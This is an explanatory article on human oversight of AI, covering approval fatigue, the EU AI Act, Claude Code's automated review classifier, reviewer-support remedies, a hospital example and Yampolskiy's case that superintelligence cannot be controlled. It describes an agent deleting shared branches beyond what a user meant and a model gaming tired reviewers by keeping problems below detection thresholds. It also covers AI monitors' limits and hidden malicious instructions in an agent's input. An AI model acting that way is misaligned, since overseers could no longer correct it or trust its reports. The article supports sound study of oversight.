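# Human oversight of advanced AI: whether it can work, and other ways to govern AI

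## What human oversight of AI means and what it requires

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Governments write it into law, companies promise it to their customers, and it is often the last safeguard once a system is running. How much protection it gives depends greatly on the overseer's position, as an example from software development can show.

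A developer is using Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs code on the user's behalf. It is an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with little direction. In manual mode, the program shows a command and waits for approval before running it. The first ninety-nine commands today were harmless. The developer has now told the agent to clean up old branches, the parallel versions of a project that programmers keep while they work, meaning those on the developer's own machine. The hundredth command deletes a batch of branches from the server that the whole team shares. The approval request looks like the other ninety-nine, and the developer clicks "approve".

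The scene is an invention, but its parts are real. A misread request about old branches is among the examples that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts from the company's incident log. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day, and users approve 97% of the requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most commands are safe. More telling is that users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, against 3% of single commands. (Anthropic published these numbers while arguing for an automated check in place of the requests, so it had a reason to stress how poorly they work.)

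### Oversight and control

Laws and company policies often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reviews how writers on management and on AI use the two words and proposes a distinction. In the paper's terms, control means technical and operational measures taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, such as programmed limits, a sealed-off environment for the software, a shutdown procedure, or a person who must approve each action. Oversight happens after the fact or is part of policy and governance. It includes audits of logs, accident reports, liability for harm and reviews by outsiders, and is meant to detect failures, correct them and give organisations a reason to prevent more. Oversight can prevent harm only when people also have some control over the system, so an alarm that flags strange behaviour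 is of little use if nobody can stop the system.

Under this distinction, the developer's click is control, and the team leader's reading of the log the next morning is oversight. European law and most researchers use "human oversight" for both. The narrower sense is still useful to anyone reading a company's promises, because a firm can have logs, quarterly reviews and a responsible committee but no way to stop the deletion while it is happening.

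Human oversight requires more than a person's presence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity by people whom an organisation has chosen and trained for it, and judges its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, similarly warns in its TechDispatch briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a human does not by itself improve outcomes. The briefing examines a dozen assumptions that often turn out to be false, including that operators have the authority to decide and that a human and a machine together do better than either alone.

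### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the three usual terms for a person's role in overseeing an AI system. A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system run and steps in when needed. A human over the loop sets the objectives and reviews overall performance.

"Human in the loop", the oldest of these phrases, has several meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises grave actions; and in machine learning, the person's responses help to train the model. A developer who approves an agent's commands may be doing all three with a single approval.

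The people in the loop are usually users and employees. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is there as part of a job, while the developer is there by default. Makers of chatbots tell users to check the answers, and makers of agents build in requests for approval, so much of the oversight falls to customers whom nobody selected or trained for it. Employees such as the operators who monitor a fleet of driverless cars are on the loop. Managers, regulators and the public oversee AI from further away. A hospital's compliance officer can demand that a supplier retrain a model after patients complain, and a regulator can order outside reviews or make a company liable for harm. Members of the public can appeal against an automated decision and press for different rules, though they rarely see the system itself.

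Each position has a weakness. Approving every decision is the strongest form of oversight but also the slowest, and reviewers begin to rubber-stamp when the volume rises. Watching from on the loop preserves speed but relies on vigilance, which fades, and on some signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones. Review from over the loop can cover millions of decisions but reveals harm to individuals late. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends combining the three according to the stakes, with individual approval only for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

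There is a dispute about whether the person in the loop is an overseer. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that this person is not, because someone whose approval is necessary for any output is a component of the process, while an overseer stands outside the normal chain of events and can interrupt it. The Australian Government's definition, in its *Key terms* for agentic AI, is more generous to the role but also more demanding. Under it, a human in the loop reviews inputs as well as outputs and makes the final decision. By either standard, a log of approvals is poor evidence of oversight because it shows only that someone clicked.

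### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful answer so far to the question of what the developer would have needed to stop the deletion. The group, made up of computer scientists, lawyers, psychologists and philosophers, takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and derives four conditions from it. An overseer is effective if and only if all four hold.

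*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A working stop button provides it, but a procedure in which colleagues routinely ignore the reviewer's objections does not. The developer had this power until clicking to approve the command, because refusing would have blocked it. Many users, however, give up this power in advance. By Anthropic's count, 62% have at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for commands of this type.

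*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and which action would avert it. The developer lacks this knowledge, because a line of code on a screen does not by itself show which branches match the pattern or whether a colleague has unfinished work on one of them. Someone who stopped to look could find out in a few minutes, but nobody does that a hundred times a day.

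*Self-control* is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone supervising driverless vehicles in a job so dull that a normal person would inevitably stop paying attention. They count this as a failure of oversight, whatever the person's character. By the hundredth request, the developer is close to that state. In Anthropic's own test, reviewers stopped fewer dangerous commands once they had seen fifty or more requests.

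*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to everyone's interests. The developer means the team no harm but wants to finish the task, and each careful check delays it. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in a recruiter who must both guard against unfair rankings and hire the best-ranked candidates. With agents, the conflict is part of the job, because the person who gains from speed is also supposed to do the checks that slow the work.

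So the developer had the power to prevent the harm but lacked the other conditions to varying degrees. Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so a person who lacks one of them is not fully responsible for what goes wrong. The record will still show that the developer approved the command. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

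Much of the loss of attention and knowledge in human oversight comes from automation bias and approval fatigue, which are easy to confuse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, because people rely on the output instead of looking for themselves. It grows as the machine gets better. When a system is nearly always right, turning to other work is reasonable, and after a long spell without bad consequences it becomes what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests in a row. It doesn't require trust, so a developer who thinks poorly of an AI agent can still click through its hundredth request. Having reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's answer may help against automation bias. The obvious step against approval fatigue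 is to send people fewer requests and save their attention for the ones that matter.

The four conditions come from conceptual analysis. An organisation can use them to decide what to examine, but Sterz and colleagues leave open how much knowledge or power is enough in a given setting. The conditions also describe an individual, but others could have made several of the easiest fixes in the developer's case. Anthropic could have made the deletion look different from a routine command, and the team could have locked its shared branches. Manheim and Homewood quote three legal scholars who say that "humans aren't a regulatory or design patch" for faults in the system as a whole.

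### What European law requires

The best-known legal duty of oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It covers high-risk systems, a class made up of AI that is, or serves as a safety component of, certain regulated products, and AI intended for one of the sensitive areas in the Act's Annex III, such as education or the administration of justice. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

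- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide against using the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Sterz and colleagues find three of their four conditions in this list. The fourth, fitting intentions, has little direct equivalent because the law regulates conduct, not motives. Sterz and colleagues also consider the list uneven, because it singles out automation bias but omits exhaustion and motivation, and covers the system's output but not its input.

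Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point to a larger gap in the Act. Providers must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must monitor the system and assign oversight to competent people with training and authority. But the Act does not clearly require the deployer, which is closest to the harm, to put the provider's measures into practice.

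Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The main high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026 because standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, but for regulated products the European Commission may limit the article's application where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

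Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome. According to Baum and Laux, Article 22 concerns whether a human was involved in the decision, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns whether the oversight was effective. A reviewer who approves everything could therefore satisfy Article 22 but not Article 14.

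Neither article helps the developer much. Deleting some branches is not a significant automated decision about a person, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that most AI agents meet the AI Act's general definition of an AI system but are not necessarily high-risk.

### What AI agents changed

Article 14 was written when the typical AI system produced a score or recommendation, and a person could object before acting on it. An agent takes many actions on its own, which changes oversight in three ways.

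AI agents take more steps, and a person could be asked to approve each one. They also act quickly. Manheim and Homewood describe a "speed mismatch", in which harm occurs before a person can understand the situation and react. Changes to complex software are also hard to oversee because their effects are very often unclear even to the software's developers. Manheim and Homewood conclude that real-time oversight of such changes is not meaningful, and they look to automated tests or formal guarantees instead. Some actions also cannot be undone. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that an automatic shutdown works only if someone has foreseen the events that should trigger it, and that a rollback works only if there is a safe earlier state to return to. There may be no such state after data is deleted or a password is leaked. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out an economic problem, which may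 be the most stubborn. People use agents to avoid supervising each step, so every check reduces the benefit of using one.

Anthropic has responded by moving the developer from in the loop to on the loop. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have by default used a second AI model to review the agent's actions and block those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval. In Anthropic's tests, the AI reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. It does not tire, but it can make its own kinds of mistakes. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves.

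Some people believe that oversight can work if organisations design it well, with trained reviewers, fewer and better-chosen decisions, and AI tools that help people check other AI. Others think no such arrangement will keep control of systems far more capable than their supervisors. This second view can become fatalism, the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever people do. Another response is to change who makes the rules, by having communities and workers govern their own data and models, or by using assemblies of citizens chosen by lot. Some researchers would rather change the AI so that it needs less watching. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether people notice when an AI system goes wrong, whether checks can keep up as AI becomes more capable, and whether communities can influence the few companies that build the most capable models.

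## The view that oversight can be made to work

Few defenders of human oversight defend it as companies practise it today. Most accept that someone who approves a hundred requests in a row is a weak safeguard, but they disagree about how to fix this. One approach, reviewer support, keeps people checking what AI does but gives them fewer decisions, more rest and regular practice so that they can do it well. In another, automated review, people write the rules and AI systems check each action against them. The two approaches conflict because automated review removes some of the practice that reviewer support tries to protect.

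### The irony of automation

The case for supporting reviewers goes back to the automation of industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, wrote in *Ironies of Automation* that engineers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are usually checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it does not. Ironically, better automation makes both tasks harder.

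Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshoot and undershoot the target. Someone who has spent years watching a screen may be a beginner again, and they have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. They also have to know the current state of the plant. Operators who ran the process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

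Watching is no easier, since vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people can watch effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms must do the monitoring, which leaves open who notices when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Companies also ask operators to check a computer's decisions, even though they installed the computer because it makes those decisions better than the operators do. If engineers can fully specify a decision, the computer makes it faster and weighs more variables than any person could follow. The operator cannot check each step in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable, at what Bainbridge called a "meta-level".

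Reviewer support and automated review can therefore both draw on the same paper. To support reviewers, Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if managers dismissed that idea, and thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. The finding that people cannot watch for rare faults is also an early argument for automated review. Bainbridge added that nobody should build a process that can fail within seconds if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

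A worry raised in 1983 is still particularly relevant. The people who monitored the first automated plants had learned to run them by hand, but later generations would not have that knowledge. Many of the programmers and radiologists who check AI today also learned their work without AI.

### How overseeing AI agents wears people down

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that performing the role weakens the attention, judgement and expertise it requires.

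Oversight is difficult partly because there is so much material to follow. To supervise an agent properly, a person has to track its written reasoning, its choice of tools, the exact instructions it gives them, its changing plans and its output. Under that load, people fall back on fast, habitual thinking and do not easily switch to slow, deliberate thinking partway through a task. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

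In the longer term, delegating work damages people's skills because they get less practice at looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and noticing when something is wrong. Beginners may never learn enough to check the work. Experts are vulnerable too, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum article from July 2026, describes the same mechanism from an organisation's point of view. It gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and may become worse at noticing a strategic omission. The article judges oversight by whether the reviewer could still do the job without the AI. It says that in many cases the reviewer already could not, but offers no survey of reviewers to support this.

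Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi wrote a position paper and ran no experiment of their own. Their evidence for the decline comes from decades of research on automation, studies of people using chatbots, and developers' accounts of how tedious supervising an agent has become. The research on automation is solid. The claim that overseeing AI agents erodes skill in the same way is a plausible extrapolation from it, but nobody has yet followed a large group of agent users for years.

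Careless approval may also change the AI. Developers train many models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how often users approve or reject what they do. If a tired reviewer approves a plan because its explanation is fluent, and the developer counts this approval as a success, further training will favour whatever gets approved quickly, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Such outputs encourage the next reviewer to check less carefully, and that reviewer's approval also counts as a success.

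This can happen without any developer intending it, wherever approval stands in for what the developer wants, which is correct action that someone has checked. Researchers call the general problem reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure was for. Here the exploitable part of the measure is the human reviewer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe a worse version, in which a model learns which failures people tend to notice and keeps its problematic behaviour below that threshold. They call the loop potential and do not report a product in which anyone has measured it from end to end. The parts of the loop are better documented. Users do prefer and trust models that agree with them.

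### Repairing the reviewer's job

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi collect more than twenty remedies, some for companies that build agents and some for organisations that use them. Most come from earlier research on automation and on how people use computers, and a few are the authors' own proposals.

A reviewer can commit to a view before seeing the AI's. This counters anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees, and leaves a record for later analysis. However, the reviewer has to do the whole task, so the AI saves little time. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work. Committing first also works better for a diagnosis than for an agent's fortieth command, about which the user had no prior view. It makes sense for a small number of important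 judgements.

For agents, gating is more useful. The agent stops before a consequential action until a person explicitly verifies it, ideally by choosing among several options rather than accepting or rejecting one. The person might also be prompted to state what assumption the approval rests on. To keep these stops rare, the organisation specifies in advance what the agent may do without asking, and the agent presents related changes together after finishing a unit of work.

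Approval gates have to come at the right moment and show the right detail. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of the commands that carry it out. And if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the user learns of the action too late to stop it.

An organisation can test its reviewers by inserting known mistakes into the agent's output and recording whether they find them. A miss can trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Without such a test, the organisation may discover that its reviewers are inattentive only after an accident. It can also check for inattention less intrusively, by watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for reviewers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise.

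Bainbridge warned against a similar idea. Artificially raising the rate of computer failure would keep operators alert, but they would stop trusting the system. The warning applies less if the organisation tells reviewers afterwards which items were tests, but it is still a reason to plant few of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that such monitoring is workplace surveillance. Managers may use the results in performance reviews, and people who know what is being measured will adjust their work to score well on it.

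Rotation, enforced breaks and shared shifts address ordinary tiredness. People can rotate between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. A stronger measure is to have reviewers regularly do the underlying work themselves without AI, though the employer then has to accept slower work. Pilots already have to do some flying without the autopilot. The World Economic Forum article argues that institutions should require the equivalent for knowledge workers, because people will skip voluntary practice when they are busy.

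Separation of roles addresses motive by requiring that the person who approves an action is not the one who gains when it goes ahead. In the developer's case, a colleague could have approved the action. Someone working alone has no such colleague. This is a serious gap in the programme because so many people who oversee agents are simply their users.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want organisations to combine the remedies, which makes sense because some keep working when the reviewer's judgement declines. Breaks, rotation, separate roles and planted errors do not depend on that judgement at the moment of decision, whereas a prompt to think harder does. Still, the inventory is a synthesis of separate findings, and the authors call for tests of how it performs with agents. The remedies also face a commercial obstacle, because early evidence suggests that users like systems less when those systems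 reduce overreliance.

### Objections to reviewer support

Some critics think that the effects on people are modest and temporary, and that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that users can evaluate the page a search engine returns, but have to authorise an agent's actions while a longer plan is already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve.

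People adapt their oversight of agents somewhat as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that, in Anthropic's study of how people use its agents, new users interrupted Claude Code in roughly 5% of turns and experienced users in roughly 9%, even though the experienced users approved more actions automatically. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* interprets this to mean that users develop a better sense of when to step in as their trust grows. That may be right, but the figures do not establish it. A new user who checks each action beforehand has less need to interrupt, so some of the rise would occur even if experienced users were no better at spotting trouble.

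Another objection is that better tools, such as clearer explanations, fuller logs and more transparent reasoning, will be enough. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi partly agree, since several of their own remedies are tools. But an explanation helps only a reader who has the expertise and attention to assess it, and a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust. An interface also can't shorten the reviewer's shift or provide the right training. This reply seems sound, and it makes the employer responsible as well as the software company.

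The last objection is that developers will make AI reliable enough not to need oversight. Supporters of oversight reply that nobody has demonstrated this, while laws and safety policies require oversight now. If developers pursue that reliability by training on people's preferences, tired reviewers will produce bad training data. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi accept such training only where someone audits the approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality. They also observe that developers increasingly replace human feedback with AI feedback, which further weakens human correction.

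### Planning for overseers who fail

The remedies so far concern individual reviewers and their employers. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) draws on democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka observed that people can trust a democracy partly because distrust is built into its institutions. Elections, courts and the separation of powers guard against office-holders who may fail or misbehave. Laux proposes building the same distrust into the oversight of AI, because overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives.

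Laux distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision before it is final, such as a doctor considering an AI's recommendation, from those who review and correct decisions afterwards, such as auditors and appeal bodies. (Baum and Laux later reserved the word "overseer" for people outside the normal chain of decisions.) Six principles then follow:

- **Justification:** a public body explains why it uses the AI system and produces evidence, from experiments if necessary, that its overseers can do their job.
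- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they do not go easy on a company in the hope of being hired again.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide together, much as a jury protects against one corrupt juror.
- **Limited powers:** no oversight body can monopolise decisions, and others of comparable technical skill can check it.
- **Accountability:** people affected by a decision can complain or appeal, and overseers might be liable for negligence.
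- **Transparency:** the public can see how the oversight works, how well overseers perform in tests and whether they use AI themselves.

The principles sometimes conflict. Rotating auditors protects their independence but leaves them less experienced, so Laux would combine some rotation with a minimum standard of competence. Group decisions need careful rules, because groups can amplify their members' errors. The draft of the EU's AI Act that Laux examined required two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. Laux says that if the aim was better judgement, the law should add a third person, because two people are almost always too few for pooling their views to improve accuracy.

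Laux expects every applicable principle to improve overseers' incentives, but the effects on their competence are less certain, and rotation may reduce it. Institutionalised distrust is therefore better at keeping overseers honest than at making them competent, so it complements practice and training but cannot replace them. Laux designed it mainly for public bodies, and a private firm has less reason to publish how its reviewers performed.

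In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) draws on research into radiology, policing, finance and law to argue that professionals create expertise through their dealings with one another, and that competence isn't something a reviewer simply possesses. A person's ability to question an AI system therefore depends on relationships with colleagues, the developers and the people the decisions affect.

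AI can unintentionally weaken these relationships. A precise-looking risk score gives a professional less reason to ask a colleague. Chatbots may also make criticism harder to take, and Banks cites a study in which leading models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did. Professionals should therefore maintain working relationships even when they involve conflict. They can also work with developers to choose and correct data and to monitor models, because users and developers each see faults that the other misses. Banks doesn't test the theory, but it identifies a risk that most buyers of AI ignore. For example, a hospital might end up with worse oversight if it buys a better interface but drops its weekly case meeting.

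### People set the rules, AI checks the actions

The case for automated review starts with the number of actions AI agents take. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), agents act too fast and too often for the person legally responsible for them to control, and the problem becomes acute when a few people answer for many agents. If one person supervises ten agents and each takes an action every ten seconds, that person has one second for each decision, which is too little time however rested or well trained they are.

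*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws the same conclusion. It recommends that humans make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Between those points, oversight would rely on monitoring, batch review and AI assistance. Organisations would relax the approval requirements only once an agent had proved reliable.

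Anthropic's Claude Code is the most prominent example of automated review. The user or organisation defines which systems are trusted, which kinds of action to block and which exceptions to allow. A classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into permitted and blocked, then checks each risky action against these rules and the user's request. It should block the deletion of the old branches from the shared server, because a vague request to clean up does not clearly authorise an irreversible step that affects others. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user.

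Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature as a preview in March. Anthropic made it generally available in July and the default on 14 August. In October, the company announced that it would extend the default to new sessions in most of its Claude apps, which brings automated review to many people who have never written code.

The best argument for the change is that people often weren't reviewing commands carefully before it. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips permission requests. As of June 2026, about half of those who used the command-line version had also written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Engineers at the payroll company Gusto had also been moving toward looser permissions before their firm adopted automated review.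 For such users, the classifier adds a check where they had little or none. In Anthropic's test, it caught 89% of planted dangerous commands, while people caught 13.6%.

Speed is the other attraction. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a user describes an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., with nobody awake to approve anything, and had three proposed code changes ready by the end. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the mode deliver about 25% more such changes. That figure compares customers who chose the mode with those who did not, so some of the difference may be because keener users were more likely to choose it.

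People still make decisions in this arrangement, but earlier and about larger things. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a mode in which Claude shows its whole plan before it acts, and the user can edit or reject it. Anthropic finds that users most want a say in the overall strategy, which fits the fact that they reject plans at a much higher rate than single commands. As with gates, the weakness is that an acceptable plan can contain a harmful command, which automated review relies on the classifier to catch.

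That approach relies heavily on another AI system. *Law at the Speed of AI* objects that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they watch, and that monitoring can identify a problem without preventing it. Anthropic's design answers part of this objection, because the classifier can block an action and does not read the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. The design leaves open the harder question of how a check can keep up when the supervised system is the more capable one.

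The day after the announcement, the independent developer Simon Willison accepted that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads. Installing a harmful software package, for instance, might look like a normal step in running a test. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm. This is an old and good engineering approach, although an agent with little access is also less useful.

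### Where the two programmes conflict

With automated review, people no longer see what the agent normally does, and they return when the classifier has blocked the agent repeatedly. This is Bainbridge's takeover problem in a new setting. A person takes control at an unusual moment, perhaps after hours of doing something else, and first has to work out what has been going on.

The people who write the rules need expertise as well. To write a good rule against deleting shared branches, for example, someone has to know how teams use those branches and what happens when one is deleted. If agents do the work and classifiers check it, fewer people will acquire that knowledge, and the rules may become outdated without anyone noticing.

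Supporters of automated review have a strong answer to part of this objection. Clicking "approve" is a poor way to practise any skill. Developers learn to program by programming, and they lose the skill when an agent takes over that work, even if they still approve each command. An organisation that wants to preserve skill can schedule unaided work, and removing ninety-seven routine approvals could free the time for it.

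Supporters of human reviewers can answer that the published comparison is unfair. Anthropic tested its classifier against people who received a stream of individual requests, with none of the remedies that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose. The result shows that automated review beats the existing practice, which both programmes already consider bad, but not that it would beat a rested reviewer with a separate role and ten well-chosen decisions a day. Anthropic conceded in an earlier engineering article that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

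The conflict is therefore smaller than it first appears for skill, because people lose skill mainly by delegating the work. It is real for awareness of what the system is doing, because a person who is not following an agent cannot take over from it quickly, and scheduled practice on other tasks does not change that. Unaided practice is possible under automated review, but someone has to pay for it, and Anthropic's announcement promotes faster work without mentioning practice.

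A fair trial would give well-supported reviewers and a classifier the same actions to check, then test the reviewers' unaided skill some months later. Neither Anthropic nor Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi report such a trial. Some advice already combines the programmes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, recommends letting automated policy handle low-risk actions, limiting how much each reviewer has to check, planting errors for reviewers to catch, and reserving some decisions for people so that they keep their skills.

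### A hospital under both programmes

Gaube and colleagues describe an AI tool that analyses CT scans of the head for acute bleeding, highlights suspicious areas and gives a probability. The dangers are a missed bleed, a late diagnosis and unnecessary treatment. The hypothetical example below applies the two programmes to this tool.

Under reviewer support, a radiologist reads every scan. For a share of them, the software hides the AI's marks until the radiologist has recorded a finding. The department occasionally inserts an old scan with a known diagnosis and a wrong AI mark. It also limits the length of reading sessions and has radiologists work some sessions without the tool. A senior radiologist who has no speed targets audits the results together with someone trained in statistics because, as Laux notes, an auditor needs different skills from a doctor. The department meets weekly to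 discuss cases in which people and the AI disagreed.

This would probably catch many of the tool's mistakes and would keep the radiologists in practice, but it would save them little time. When one radiologist is working at night with a queue of emergencies, committing to a view before seeing the AI's marks could delay treatment for a patient who is bleeding. The hospital would therefore have to suspend that step for urgent scans, where errors matter most.

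Under automated review, the hospital sets two probability thresholds for the tool. The tool alerts the emergency team immediately if a scan scores above the higher threshold, and passes the scan as normal without a radiologist if it scores below the lower one. A second AI system compares each result with the image and the patient's record, and sends contradictions and uncertain cases to a person. A clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change, and can order the supplier to retrain the tool.

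Setting the thresholds is now the most important human decision in the department. A lower threshold for alerts finds more bleeds but produces more false alarms, so the hospital has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to miss fewer bleeds. Laux makes the general point that people who set such thresholds influence every later result, even when nobody looks at the individual case. The arrangement works as well at night as during the day. But if both AI systems miss the same unusual bleed, no person sees the scan in time. Radiologists who receive only difficult cases also see few normal scans, which makes it harder for junior doctors to learn what normal looks like.

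Success with coding agents does not easily carry over to this setting. Reid and colleagues point out that software is a favourable case, because programs can test the output and errors show up quickly. A hospital, by contrast, may not learn of a missed bleed until the patient returns.

In a mixed arrangement, the AI would sort the scans so that people read urgent ones first, and radiologists would read a random share of the apparently normal ones without its help. These readings would give radiologists practice, train juniors and check the tool, but the check would be slow. If the department read ten random scans a day this way, one in two hundred of the scans the tool marked normal showed a bleed, and the radiologists found every one, they would find a missed bleed about once every twenty days. That is enough to estimate the tool's error rate over a year, but a sudden fault could harm several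 patients before radiologists noticed it in the sample, so the hospital would still need the safety officer and the automatic alarms.

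## The view that far more capable AI cannot be kept under control

A hospital can withdraw faulty scan-reading software because it does one narrow job and cannot prevent its own removal. Some researchers think people could not do the same with a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field. They can accept that rested reviewers and automated checks make today's systems safer, but they claim that no such arrangement will work beyond some level of capability. Part of their argument is about what happens when people try to supervise something faster and more capable than themselves, and part is mathematical. The mathematical part is more certain, but it proves less than the papers' titles suggest.

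### Safety that can never fail

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the starkest case for this view. Computer scientists normally show that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that safety researchers skipped this step, since nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people could control a superintelligence in principle. The paper concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because a method that controlled such a system would also work on easier ones, and because Yampolskiy expects developers to reach this case eventually and to have only one chance to get it right.

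In a 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy compared permanent control of AI to a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He argued that developers may do a good job with the next few models, but that the systems will keep improving, eventually change their own code, and encounter people who want to misuse them. The owner of a hacked account can get a new password, but an existential failure would leave no chance to try again. In his view, developers would therefore have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug on the first attempt, and keep it free of bugs for a century or more.

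This reasoning is partly right, because small risks add up. If the chance of an irrecoverable failure were a constant 1% a year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of getting through a century. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be about 90%. These rates are invented, but they also show that zero bugs is a stricter standard than good odds of survival require. Most bugs do not threaten everyone, and a risk that is tiny, or that shrinks quickly as engineers learn, can leave good odds over a hundred years. Yampolskiy, however, thinks "Safer AI" is the best that people can hope for, and considers anything short of complete safety insufficient where humanity's survival is at stake. That standard is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and someone could reject it while agreeing with every technical point in the paper.

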